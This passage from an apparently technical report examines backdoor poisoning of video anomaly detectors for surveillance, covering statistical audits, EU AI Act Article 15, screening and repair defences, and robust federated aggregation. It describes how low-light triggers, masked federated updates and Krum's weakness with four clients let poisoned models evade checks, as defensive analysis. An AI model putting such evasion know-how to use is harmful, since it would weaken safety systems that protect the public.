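Holding the false-alarm rate constant matters because a detector with a higher threshold misses more events even if nobody has tampered with it. The evaluator should set the threshold on separate normal videos and then check the false alarms by day and by night. If the suspect model gives lower scores to all dark footage, it will miss more assaults at night but also raise fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for night footage might restore most of the lost detections, but no threshold will help if the model can no longer tell dark assaults from dark normal scenes.

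Counting events instead of frames prevents long incidents from dominating the result. Suppose the test footage shows one road accident for ten minutes and ten assaults for six seconds each. A detector that flags the whole accident and none of the assaults finds 91% of the anomalous frames but only one of the eleven events.

The evaluator can vary the number of trigger frames when testing patches, flickers and other triggers that can be brief. Low light usually lasts for the whole video, so the evaluator should instead test footage filmed at several levels of darkness. This would also show whether the model's performance declines gradually as the picture gets darker or drops suddenly below a certain light level. Ordinary difficulty with dark footage is more likely to cause a gradual decline, although a sudden drop does not prove tampering.

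Re-encoding can distort estimates of how much of a backdoor survives, because it also makes ordinary recognition harder. In a hypothetical test, the suspect model misses 80% of triggered assaults before re-encoding and the reference model misses 10%, a gap of 70 points. After re-encoding, they miss 45% and 15%, a gap of 30 points. The backdoor therefore keeps 30/70, or 43%, of its original effect. Dividing the suspect model's two attack success rates (45/80) would give 56%, because it would count errors caused by compression as effects of the backdoor.

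Frame-rate changes deserve a separate test, particularly for triggers that depend on timing. Hammoud and colleagues used a lag of two frames on UCF-101, which is less than a tenth of a second at 25 frames per second. A system that keeps five frames per second might remove such a lag almost completely.

A test of persistence must use a reference model from the same round as the suspect model, because miss rates change as training continues. Kaur and colleagues also measured how long the ASR took to become steady, using its standard deviation over ten rounds. The standard deviation fell to within 10 points after 21 to 77 rounds and to within 5 points after 279 to 512. In four of the ten FedProx configurations, it never settled within 3 points. A low standard deviation doesn't mean the backdoor is harmless, since a backdoor that works 60% of the time in every round has a standard deviation of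 zero.

### A worked audit

Suppose the operators' test set has 190 normal videos and 190 anomalous ones, 40 of which show anomalies in low light. The operators have set each model's threshold so that the model raises false alarms on 10% of normal videos. The results below are invented.

| Test videos | Number | Reference model wrong | Suspect model wrong | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
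| Low-light anomalies | 40 | 10 (25%) | 22 (55%) | +30.0 points |
| Other anomalies | 150 | 30 (20%) | 32 (21%) | +1.3 points |
| Normal | 190 | 19 (10%) | 19 (10%) | 0 |
| All | 380 | 59 (15.5%) | 73 (19.2%) | +3.7 points |

Overall accuracy falls from 84.5% to 80.8%, which would not set off an alarm at the 5-point limit from the STAIN-FL study. An attack that added 18 errors across the 380 videos would also stay under the limit, lowering accuracy by 4.7 points. If all 18 errors were on low-light anomalies, the model would miss 28 of the 40, or 70%.

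Forty videos are a small sample, so the operators need to know how much of the 30-point rise could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the two miss rates are 14% to 40% for the reference model and 40% to 69% for the suspect model. They just touch, which might seem to leave room for doubt. But both models processed the same 40 videos, and comparing them video by video gives a clearer answer:

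| | Suspect model detects | Suspect model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model detects** | 17 | 13 |
| **Reference model misses** | 1 | 9 |

The two models disagree on 14 videos. If they were equally good in low light, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. A split of 13 to 1 or worse, in either direction, has a probability of

$$p=2\cdot\frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}}{2^{14}}=\frac{30}{16{,}384}\approx 0.0018$$

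This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. An approximate 95% interval for the rise itself uses the same counts:

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Here $b=13$ is the number of videos that only the suspect model misses, $c=1$ is the number that only the reference model misses, and $n=40$. The suspect model's miss rate is 30 points higher, with an interval of about 14 to 46. If the suspect model alone misses six of the other 150 anomalies and the reference model alone misses four, the interval runs from −3 to +5 points, so there is no clear change outside low light.

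The operators have to keep the result for each video, because the totals are not enough for this test. The reference model would still have missed 10 videos and the suspect model 22 if 20 videos had been missed only by the suspect model and 8 only by the reference model. The same test would then give a $p$ of 0.036, which is much weaker evidence.

The calculation treats the 40 videos as independent. If they came from only four cameras, ten from each, one badly placed camera could cause several misses. Dividing the number of videos by $1+(m-1)\rho$ corrects for this, where $m$ is the number of videos per camera and $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one camera are. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.2$, the divisor is 2.8, so the 40 videos provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The operators would get more information by collecting a few videos from each of many cameras.

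McNemar's test also compares only these two models, so it does not account for random variation between training runs. The other reference models show how large that variation is. If 19 of them miss between 7 and 14 of the low-light anomalies, a model that misses 22 is well outside the normal range. The operators should then keep the model out of service and have someone check the original labels, since either deliberate tampering or an accident in the data could produce this result.

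### Known and unknown triggers

A developer who tests a defence has usually planted the trigger, so they know what it is. They can measure the ASR directly and need only one comparison, which they can plan in advance. But the defence may work only against the triggers the developer thought of. Abbasi and colleagues recommend also testing defences against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and change their attack to avoid it.

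An auditor who receives a finished model also has to search for the trigger, and can start with a list of natural conditions such as darkness, rain and crowds. What else they can do depends on their access. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can inspect a model's internals or training data from those who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Testing the model under each condition requires only the second kind of access and a reference model.

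The search creates a statistical problem. Suppose the auditor checks 20 conditions in a clean model and counts any result with $p$ below 0.05 as suspicious. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

An auditor who tests enough conditions will therefore usually find one that looks like a backdoor, even in a clean model. Testing pairs of conditions, such as rain at night or a crowd indoors, makes false alarms more likely, because 20 conditions form 190 pairs.

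The Bonferroni correction divides the limit of 0.05 by the number of checks. With 20 conditions, the limit becomes 0.0025, and the low-light result in the worked audit is still significant, with a p-value of 0.0018. If the auditor also tested all 190 pairs of conditions, making 210 checks, the limit would be about 0.00024 and the same result would not be significant. The four operators named low light in their threat statement before the test, so for them it is a single planned comparison and needs no correction.

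Stricter limits also make real backdoors harder to find. With one planned comparison, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if at least six videos change from detected to missed and none change in the other direction. In a group of 40, that raises the miss rate by 15 percentage points. With 20 conditions, the minimum is ten videos, or 25 points. Many conditions will have far fewer than 40 anomalous videos, and for those the auditor may be unable to confirm even a very effective backdoor.

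If time allows, it is better to use the existing test set to pick the one or two most suspicious conditions, then collect new footage of those conditions and run one planned test on each. A chance result will usually disappear in the new footage. If nothing looks suspicious, the auditor still can't conclude that the model has no backdoor, so the report should list the conditions tested, the number of videos in each and the smallest rise the test could have detected.

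### Do existing benchmarks help?

A shared benchmark would let evaluators compare their tests on the same attacks. *BackdoorVLM* covers 12 attacks and five kinds of planted behaviour, but only on image-language models, not video. Abbasi and colleagues, whose survey includes video, list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as a gap in the field.

Evaluators can still copy parts of *BackdoorVLM*'s design. For every attack, it reports ordinary performance and how often the planted behaviour occurs with and without the trigger. This exposes models that misbehave all the time and would otherwise seem to have a very successful backdoor. A video version would also need triggers of different lengths, several frame-sampling methods, compressed copies of each video and a matched reference model. Until one exists, evaluators will probably have to assemble their own tests from the code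 and datasets of separate studies, which makes results hard to compare.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses poisoning in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or pretrained components. The Act calls manipulation of pretrained components model poisoning.

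This definition of model poisoning is narrower than the usual one in federated learning research because it leaves out the updates that clients send to a server. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a dishonest agency that takes part in joint training is an authorised participant, so the requirement's application to that agency is debatable. The article also lists "model flaws" among the weaknesses that safeguards must address, and a lawyer could argue that a backdoor is one, whoever planted it.

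The article also requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the accuracy metrics they used, in its instructions for use. It does not require separate figures for each scene condition, so the suspect model in the worked audit could truthfully be labeled 80.8% accurate. Systems that continue to learn after installation must also have safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An example would be a detector that retrains on assaults it missed and filed as normal.

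Article 15 sets no maximum ASR and prescribes no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research, which would help standards writers.

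The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the text of Article 15 unchanged. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
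| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in service before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row could matter most to the four operators, since all are public bodies. If their detector is high-risk and they install it before December 2027, they may have until August 2030 to comply. They could lose that extra time if retraining the model counts as a significant change in its design.

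Whether an assault detector is high-risk depends on its intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples of systems that do and do not qualify. The 2026 regulation also treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law.

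## Screening training videos, finished models and live input

If a test shows that a model misses too many assaults in the dark, the operators still have to find the cause and then repair or replace the model. Their options depend on what they have access to. An operator who trains a model in-house can screen the training videos, then inspect the finished model and finally check live footage. Guo and colleagues point out in their overview that a customer who buys a finished model can only act after delivery. They also warn that a defence usually works well only against the kind of attack it targets.

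As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a defence designed for backdoored video models, although several new attacks on video appeared in 2025 and 2026. The evidence on how well defences work comes from applying image defences to video, mostly in three studies from 2020 and 2023.

### Records, hashes and a second look at labels

A provenance record lists where each video came from, who labelled it and who later changed the file or label. It limits the damage once somebody finds poisoned data, though it cannot show that a video is poisoned. If one annotator turns out to have relabelled assaults as normal, the operators can remove everything that person labelled and retrain the model. This works only if annotators cannot edit past entries in the record.

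File hashes caused problems for web datasets because websites re-encode images, but an operator with its own cameras can store the original files and hash them on arrival. It should also hash the labels and any stored features, since an attacker can alter those without changing the videos. Hashes do not protect against a person who stages scenes in front of the camera.

Relabelling a sample is the most direct check for false labels. Suppose a training set of 1,520 videos includes 30 low-light assaults that somebody relabelled as normal. If reviewers relabel 100 videos chosen at random, without seeing the old labels, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the 30 is

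$$1-\frac{\binom{1490}{100}}{\binom{1520}{100}}\approx 0.87$$

A targeted sample needs far less work. If the set has 120 dark videos labelled "normal", including the 30 false ones, reviewing ten of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every assault they see. If they recognise only half of those filmed in the dark, the chance with ten videos falls to about 74%. A single wrong label may be an honest mistake, so the next step would be to review a larger sample of the same annotator's labels.

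Relabelling cannot expose a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct. For that, the operators have to examine how a model represents the videos.

### Searching for unusual videos

Spectral signatures, an image defence from 2018, starts by training a model on the suspect data. For each class, the defender takes the model's internal features $r_i$ for every video, subtracts their average $\bar r$, and finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each video gets a score:

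$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring videos and retrains the model. The method assumes that poisoned videos are a minority of their class and that the trigger shifts their features in a common direction.

Zhao and colleagues tried it on the target class of their clean-label attack, which had 71 clean videos and 30 poisoned ones.

| What the attacker added | Poisoned videos removed | Poisoned videos left |
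|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger and noise | 28 | 2 |
| Optimised trigger only | 29 | 1 |
| Noise only | 12 | 18 |

This is the best result for any screening method on video, but it omits the number of clean videos removed. The defence normally deletes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender expects to be poisoned. If the defender correctly expected 30, it would delete 45 videos. At least 17 of those would be clean, which is about a quarter of the class's clean videos. In surveillance footage, those could be the rare events most needed to train the detector.

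Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack could survive the screening because it still works when less than 1% of the dataset is poisoned. But all 30 poisoned videos made up only 0.3% of the dataset, so that result does not show that two would be enough. Two videos would make up 3% to 4% of the remaining class, and the attack weakened sharply when the poisoned share of the class fell below 20%. The study does not report retraining on the screened data, which would have shown whether the attack survives.

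Activation clustering uses similar features but splits them into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, the defender treats one as poisoned. Hammoud and colleagues compared the groups with features from videos they knew to be clean. They report these results on UCF-101:

| Trigger | Poisoned videos found | Clean videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| Wave pattern | 34.2% | 15.2% |
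| Altered image frequencies | 34.1% | 13.0% |
| Frame lag | 0% | 13.1% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 12.8% |

Even the partial successes would lower the poisoning rate only slightly. In a set of 10,000 videos with 1,000 poisoned by the patch, the defence would, at these rates, remove about 340 poisoned videos and 1,280 clean ones, reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 7.9%. If the 1,000 videos were poisoned with frame lag instead, it would remove about 1,180 clean videos and no poisoned ones, raising the poisoning rate to 11.3%.

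Li and colleagues detected none of the videos poisoned with a patch, compared with 34% in the earlier study. Their version of the method treats the smaller group as the poisoned one. But in their experiment, about 95% of the videos labelled with the target class were poisoned, so even a perfect split would have flagged the clean videos. This may explain why the two studies disagree. In a detector with two large classes, the poisoned videos would more likely be a minority, and the method might do better.

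Low light raises a different problem, because clean footage labelled "normal" already includes day and night scenes, which may form two groups by themselves. A defender could instead look only at dark videos and check whether some labelled "normal" have features closer to those of known assaults, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training on separate subsets and voting

The operators can also limit the influence of any one video without identifying the poison. They divide the training set into separate subsets, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A poisoned video can then affect only one vote. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning answer and $n_2$ for the other, tampering with up to

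$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

subsets could not have changed the result. For example, if 11 of 15 models vote "assault" and four vote "normal", the result is safe against tampering with any three subsets.

How the operators divide the data affects how many subsets contain poisoned videos. If they assign 30 poisoned videos to 15 subsets at random, about 13 subsets will contain at least one. If all 30 came from two cameras and each camera's footage stays together, at most two subsets will. It therefore makes sense to split by camera if the likely attacker controls a few cameras, and by annotator if the likely attacker is an annotator who labels footage from every camera.

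A drawback of splitting by camera is that each model learns from fewer places. If only three cameras record road accidents, the models trained on the other cameras may outvote the ones that recognise an accident. With 1,520 videos in 15 subsets, each model also trains on only about 100 videos.

The guarantee is weakest where the models are least reliable. If only nine of the 15 detect a particular assault in the dark, two tampered subsets are enough to reverse the vote. All the models may also share one frozen feature extractor, and voting does not protect against a backdoor in it. Training 15 small scoring networks would take little compute, though. No one seems to have published a test of this defense on backdoored video models, so a sensible first experiment would measure how much accuracy random and camera-based splits each lose on clean data.

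### Reconstructing the trigger

A customer without the training videos can search the finished model for a trigger. For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse, an image defence from 2019, searches for the smallest mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model assign other inputs to that class:

$$\min_{m,p}\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so that class should need an unusually small mask. If $s_c$ is the mask size for class $c$, a simple anomaly index is

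$$a_c=\frac{|s_c-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

Suppose five classes need masks of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80. The median distance is 10, so the last class has an index of 80/10 = 8. Defenders usually treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

Video makes the search much larger. For a 32-frame clip, the defender has to find $32\times224\times224\times3=4{,}816{,}896$ values instead of the 150,528 for one image, and has to repeat the search for every class. Because of the computation this requires, Hammoud and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse. If the defender assumes that the same pattern appears in every frame, the number of values falls back to 150,528, but the search could then miss a flicker or a moving patch.

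Li and colleagues made the search practical by testing only ten of the 101 classes in UCF-101, including the target class. A real defender would not know which ten to choose. The table gives the target class's index for Neural Cleanse and two related methods, PT-RED and TABOR. The last column is for STRIP, which checks live input.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | Triggered videos found by STRIP |
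|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% |
| Second image blended in | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% |
| Wave pattern | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% |
| Slight warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% |
| Altered image frequencies | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% |
| Faint pattern spread over time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% |

All three searches missed the pattern spread over time. Li and colleagues report that the searches detected every other trigger, but TABOR's 1.9 for altered frequencies is below the limit of 2. The values between 2 and 4 are also weak evidence, because Li and colleagues describe the index without the scaling factor that Neural Cleanse normally applies. Without that factor, if the values for clean classes followed a bell curve, each class would exceed 2 about 18% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so about 86% of the time. The paper gives no figures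 for an untampered model, which would show how often these methods raise false alarms.

Even a patch may not produce a large index. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Neural Cleanse gave the model with the optimised patch an index below 2. They explain that the patterns reconstructed for other classes affected the network in much the same way as the real trigger, so the target class did not stand out.

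The index is useless for a detector with two classes, because the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes and both indices are therefore always exactly 1. The operators should instead compare the mask needed to make the detector classify assaults as "normal" with the masks needed for several untampered reference models. For low light, they can test dark footage directly, without a search.

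Newer image methods need less computation or search more broadly. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in CLIP models within a few hundred steps, and can represent triggers that change the whole picture. It could help with anomaly detectors that use a frozen CLIP, but the triggers it reconstructs are for still images.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) test a model for backdoors without first searching for a trigger. For each class, they train a small add-on that adjusts the model's weights, then measure the size and direction of the adjustment at one layer. A backdoor's target class should need only a small adjustment, in a direction that the existing weights already support. They run the test twice, once with clean examples and once with artificial ones. The two runs agreed on a class for about 70% of 89 backdoored models, and that class was the real target 98.4% of the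 time. When the runs disagreed, a shortlist of about two classes included the target only 63% of the time. The attacks used image triggers and poisoned 20% of the training data, so these rates may not hold for video or for weaker attacks.

### Repairing a finished model

Pruning disables units that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. Fine-tuning on clean videos is meant to remove the backdoor from the model. In distillation, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses to clean videos. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can also add it to clean videos, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the model on them.

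Li and colleagues tried most of these repairs on a SlowFast model trained on UCF-101. They also tried DBD, which changes the original training so that the network learns its features without labels. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger | No defence | DBD | Distillation | Pruning | Fine-tuning with reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
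| Faint pattern spread over time | 97.9% (81.0%) | 97.3% (41.9%) | 86.1% (75.4%) | 86.8% (80.8%) | 97.9% (81.0%) |
| Small patch | 98.6% (83.5%) | 99.7% (31.8%) | 98.3% (82.2%) | 61.7% (83.0%) | 49.3% (77.4%) |
| Second image blended in | 99.4% (83.3%) | 99.6% (39.4%) | 99.9% (64.5%) | 92.9% (83.1%) | 84.9% (77.8%) |
| Wave pattern | 99.9% (83.8%) | 99.9% (37.2%) | 99.9% (80.1%) | 96.8% (83.4%) | 22.9% (80.8%) |
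| Slight warping | 95.3% (82.0%) | 50.1% (46.9%) | 2.1% (80.5%) | 89.7% (80.8%) | 1.1% (80.8%) |
| Altered image frequencies | 83.4% (76.6%) | 68.7% (22.2%) | 1.2% (83.1%) | 8.0% (79.7%) | 0.7% (75.8%) |

No repair brought the attack's success rate below 86% when the trigger was spread over time, while distillation and fine-tuning with a reconstructed trigger nearly eliminated backdoors triggered by warping or altered frequencies. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot predict how well a repair will work.

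In the last column, both figures for the trigger spread over time are identical to those with no defence. Fine-tuning would normally change them at least slightly, so the researchers may have left the model as it was because detection had found nothing. The DBD results come from a simplified version with only ten rounds of training and without the method's final stage, which may explain its poor clean accuracy.

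Pruning did even worse in the tests by Hammoud and colleagues. On Kinetics-Sounds, they disabled units until clean accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, yet the backdoors still worked. Pruning can work much better on image models. *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), which attacked models that locate people's body joints, found pruning highly effective, though the defense required a set of clean images.

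Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from Zhang and colleagues' segmentation model. With box prompts, fine-tuning on clean data equal to 10% of the original set raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 92.2% to 98.4% and lowered outline quality from 0.586 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues' text-to-video backdoor also remained after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that clean videos do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

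A backdoor triggered by low light may therefore be easier to repair than one triggered by a secret pattern, because operators can collect dark footage, label the assaults correctly, and fine-tune the detector on it. Honest participants' training seems to have weakened the low-light backdoor in this way in the federated experiment, but nobody seems to have tested such fine-tuning as a deliberate repair for a centrally trained detector.

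Operators also have to test the model again after changing it. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) built image models that appeared clean at full size but had a working backdoor after pruning or quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits). Developers often shrink models in these ways to run them on cameras.

### Checking live footage

STRIP blends each incoming clip with several clean clips and checks how much the model's answer varies. A strong trigger should keep the answer fixed, while ordinary content should not. The defender measures the variation as average entropy over $N$ blends:

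$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{nc}\log p_{nc}$$

Here $p_{nc}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for blend $n$. For a two-class model, $H$ is 0.20 if the probabilities are always 95% and 5%, and 0.69 if they are always 50% and 50%. STRIP flags clips with unusually low $H$.

Li and colleagues set the limit so that STRIP flagged 15% of clean videos. It then caught most videos with a visible trigger, but only about 25% of those with the three fainter triggers, 10 percentage points more than flagging 15% of videos at random would catch. Hammoud and colleagues could distinguish videos with altered frequencies from clean ones on a different network, so the low detection rate does not seem to be general. But in their tests, videos with the lag, glitch and blur triggers had about the same entropy as clean ones.

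STRIP's false alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. If one clip in 1,000 contained a patch trigger, then out of 10,000 clips STRIP would flag about nine of the ten triggered ones and about 1,500 clean ones. Blending normal footage with other normal footage may also barely change a two-class detector's output, which could cause further false alarms. Blending incoming clips with footage of known assaults would be a better test, since a clip is suspicious if the detector still labels the blend "normal".

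Changing how the input is processed can weaken a trigger without detecting it. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier invisible image triggers fail after lossy compression, while an attack designed for compression still works. Video compression might also erase the faint pattern that Li and colleagues spread over time, because the pattern changes pixels by only about two brightness levels. They report no such test, although it would be easy to run and most deployed systems already compress their video.

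Some kinds of processing disrupt triggers better than others. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for image object detectors, found that defocus blur greatly reduced the ASR for some triggers while changing the contrast hardly affected it, so it combines several kinds of distortion. On video, this carries an extra risk, because blur and compression glitches can themselves be triggers. An operator who blurs every frame as a precaution could activate a blur backdoor.

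Varied frame sampling and cropping work only against triggers that are brief or small. The optimised patch of Zhao and colleagues still had an ASR of 56.3% when these methods were used during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compensate by poisoning more videos, but they did not test this, and their attack failed when they poisoned too much of the class. At run time, an operator could process several random samples of the same video and review it if the results disagree. But a real assault may also be brief, so many disagreements would have nothing to do with a backdoor.

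Several recent image defences try to remove the trigger from each input. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) hides suspicious regions and checks whether the prediction changes. To avoid deleting real content, it ignores large regions that are probably the main object or the background, so it is poorly suited to triggers such as darkness or blur. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that some earlier cleaning methods struggle with patterns spread across the whole image.

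Late fusion with a separately trained audio network reduced the success of picture triggers by about a third in the tests described earlier. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a customer could outsource the most expensive network and train the others in-house. This protects only against a dishonest contractor, because poisoned videos that supply both pictures and sound can also corrupt the networks trained in-house.

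Operators of video-language models have even less evidence to rely on. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) proposes using changes in internal processing to detect backdoors in models that combine language and images, because earlier methods depend too much on fixed signs such as patches. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) changes how such models are trained and reports lower attack success with little loss of normal performance. Both methods would need tests with sampled frames and triggers that change over time before anyone could rely on them for video.

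### Which defences have been tried against which triggers

The table covers only video results. "Found" is the share of poisoned or triggered videos that the defence identified, and "ASR" is the attack success rate after the defence was applied. The last column has no results because nobody seems to have tested these defences against low light, the trigger used in the attack on surveillance models.

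| Defence | Patch, overlay or wave in every frame | Warping or altered frequencies | Faint pattern spread over time | Lag, glitches or blur | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a sample | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Spectral signatures | 28 of 30 found (optimised patch) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Activation clustering | 0–35% found | 0–34% found | 0% found | 0% found (lag and blur) | Untested |
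| Voting across subsets | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Neural Cleanse | Plain triggers found, optimised patch missed | Warping found, altered frequencies doubtful | Missed | Untested | Untested |
| Fine-tuning with reconstructed trigger | ASR 23–85% | ASR about 1% | ASR 98%, perhaps never applied | Untested | Untested |
| Distillation | ASR 98–100% | ASR 1–2% | ASR 86% | Untested | Untested |
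| Pruning | ASR 62% or higher | ASR from 8% to very high | ASR 87% | ASR stayed very high | Untested |
| STRIP | 94–99% found | About 25% found; altered frequencies detectable in another study | 26% found | Similar to clean videos | Untested |
| Re-encoding | Patch survived JPEG compression in segmentation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Varied frames or cropping | ASR 56% (optimised patch) | Untested | ASR 96% (half the frames dropped) | Untested | Untested |
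| Late fusion with clean audio | ASR 67–75% | ASR 67–68% | Untested | ASR 63–69% | Untested |

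## Protecting federated training

The server in federated training cannot screen the clients' videos, so it can only inspect the updates it receives, change the rule for combining them, or repair the shared model afterwards. Kaur and colleagues did not test their low-light attack against any combining rule designed to stop attackers. Researchers often test such rules with ten or more clients, but groups training surveillance models can be smaller. *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, for instance, also trains its detector with four clients and gives them different mixes of normal and anomalous videos.

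### Limiting the size of an update

With plain averaging, one client can decide the result. Suppose three clients send changes of −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 for one weight. If the fourth client is an attacker and sends 2.0, the average is 0.5, and the attacker could produce any other average by sending a different number. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that every fixed weighted average has this flaw if the attacker knows the other updates.

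Norm clipping limits the length of an update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If client $k$ sends an update $\Delta w_k$ that is longer than a limit $M$, the server shrinks it to that length:

$$\Delta w_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\Delta w_k}{\max(1,\;\lVert\Delta w_k\rVert_2/M)}$$

If the server limits updates to a maximum length of $M=3$, it divides every change in an update of length 12 by four and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. It may then add a little random noise to weaken what remains of a backdoor.

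In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested limiting the length of client updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Thirty clients took part in each round, and one of them tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest clients' updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 wasn't enough on its own, but adding noise helped.

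Text models were harder to protect. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked about 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its attack also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

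Clipping is even weaker with four operators. An update of length 3 from one dishonest client in 30 moves the average by at most 0.1, but the same update from one of four equally weighted operators could move it by 0.75.

The STAIN-FL update might not exceed the limit. The attacker doubles the learning rate and multiplies the update by 1.5, but changes only 5% to 25% of the weights. If training changed all weights equally, and doubling the learning rate doubled each change, the masked update would be 0.67 to 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. The attack targets the weights that usually change least, so the real update is probably shorter than this estimate.

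### Trimming one weight at a time

Other rules ignore the most extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes the same share $\beta$ from each end, and averages the rest. With four clients and $\beta=1/4$, the two rules are identical because both average the middle two values.

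| Changes sent for one weight | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| −0.1, 0.0, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If an attacker sent the 0.9 in the first row, trimming worked well. But the 0.9 could also have come from an honest operator, the only one with night cameras, whose footage requires a change the other three do not need. Trimming gives 0.05 in both cases, so in the second the shared model learns little from the night footage.

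In the second row, the attacker and the honest night operator both send large values. Trimming removes only one of these values and gives the same result as the plain average, so it does not stop the attack.

Trimming could make a backdoor last longer. Suppose the attacker has stopped, and only the night operator has footage that would correct the damage. Its update to a weight is −0.9, while the others send −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1. Plain averaging would change the weight by −0.225, but the trimmed mean would change it by only −0.05.

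Yin and colleagues' guarantees assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For a well-behaved class of training problems, they show that the trimmed mean's error is then at most of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dishonest clients, $m$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number of examples each one holds. The attacker's contribution, the first term, shrinks as the clients collect more data, because honest updates become more alike. More footage will not have that effect if one agency films motorways and another films stairwells.

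### Krum needs a fifth client

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses one complete update instead of combining values. If $n$ clients take part and up to $f$ may be dishonest, the server gives each update a score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta w_i-\Delta w_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

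Krum's original guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so it needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. With four, $n-f-2$ is 1, and each update's score is the distance to its nearest neighbour. The two closest updates always tie for the lowest score, and Krum chooses the one from the client with the lower ID number. An attacker who could send a near copy of an honest update would be in that pair. In practice, an attacking agency would have to guess the honest update, but the guarantee is meant to hold against an attacker who knows it.

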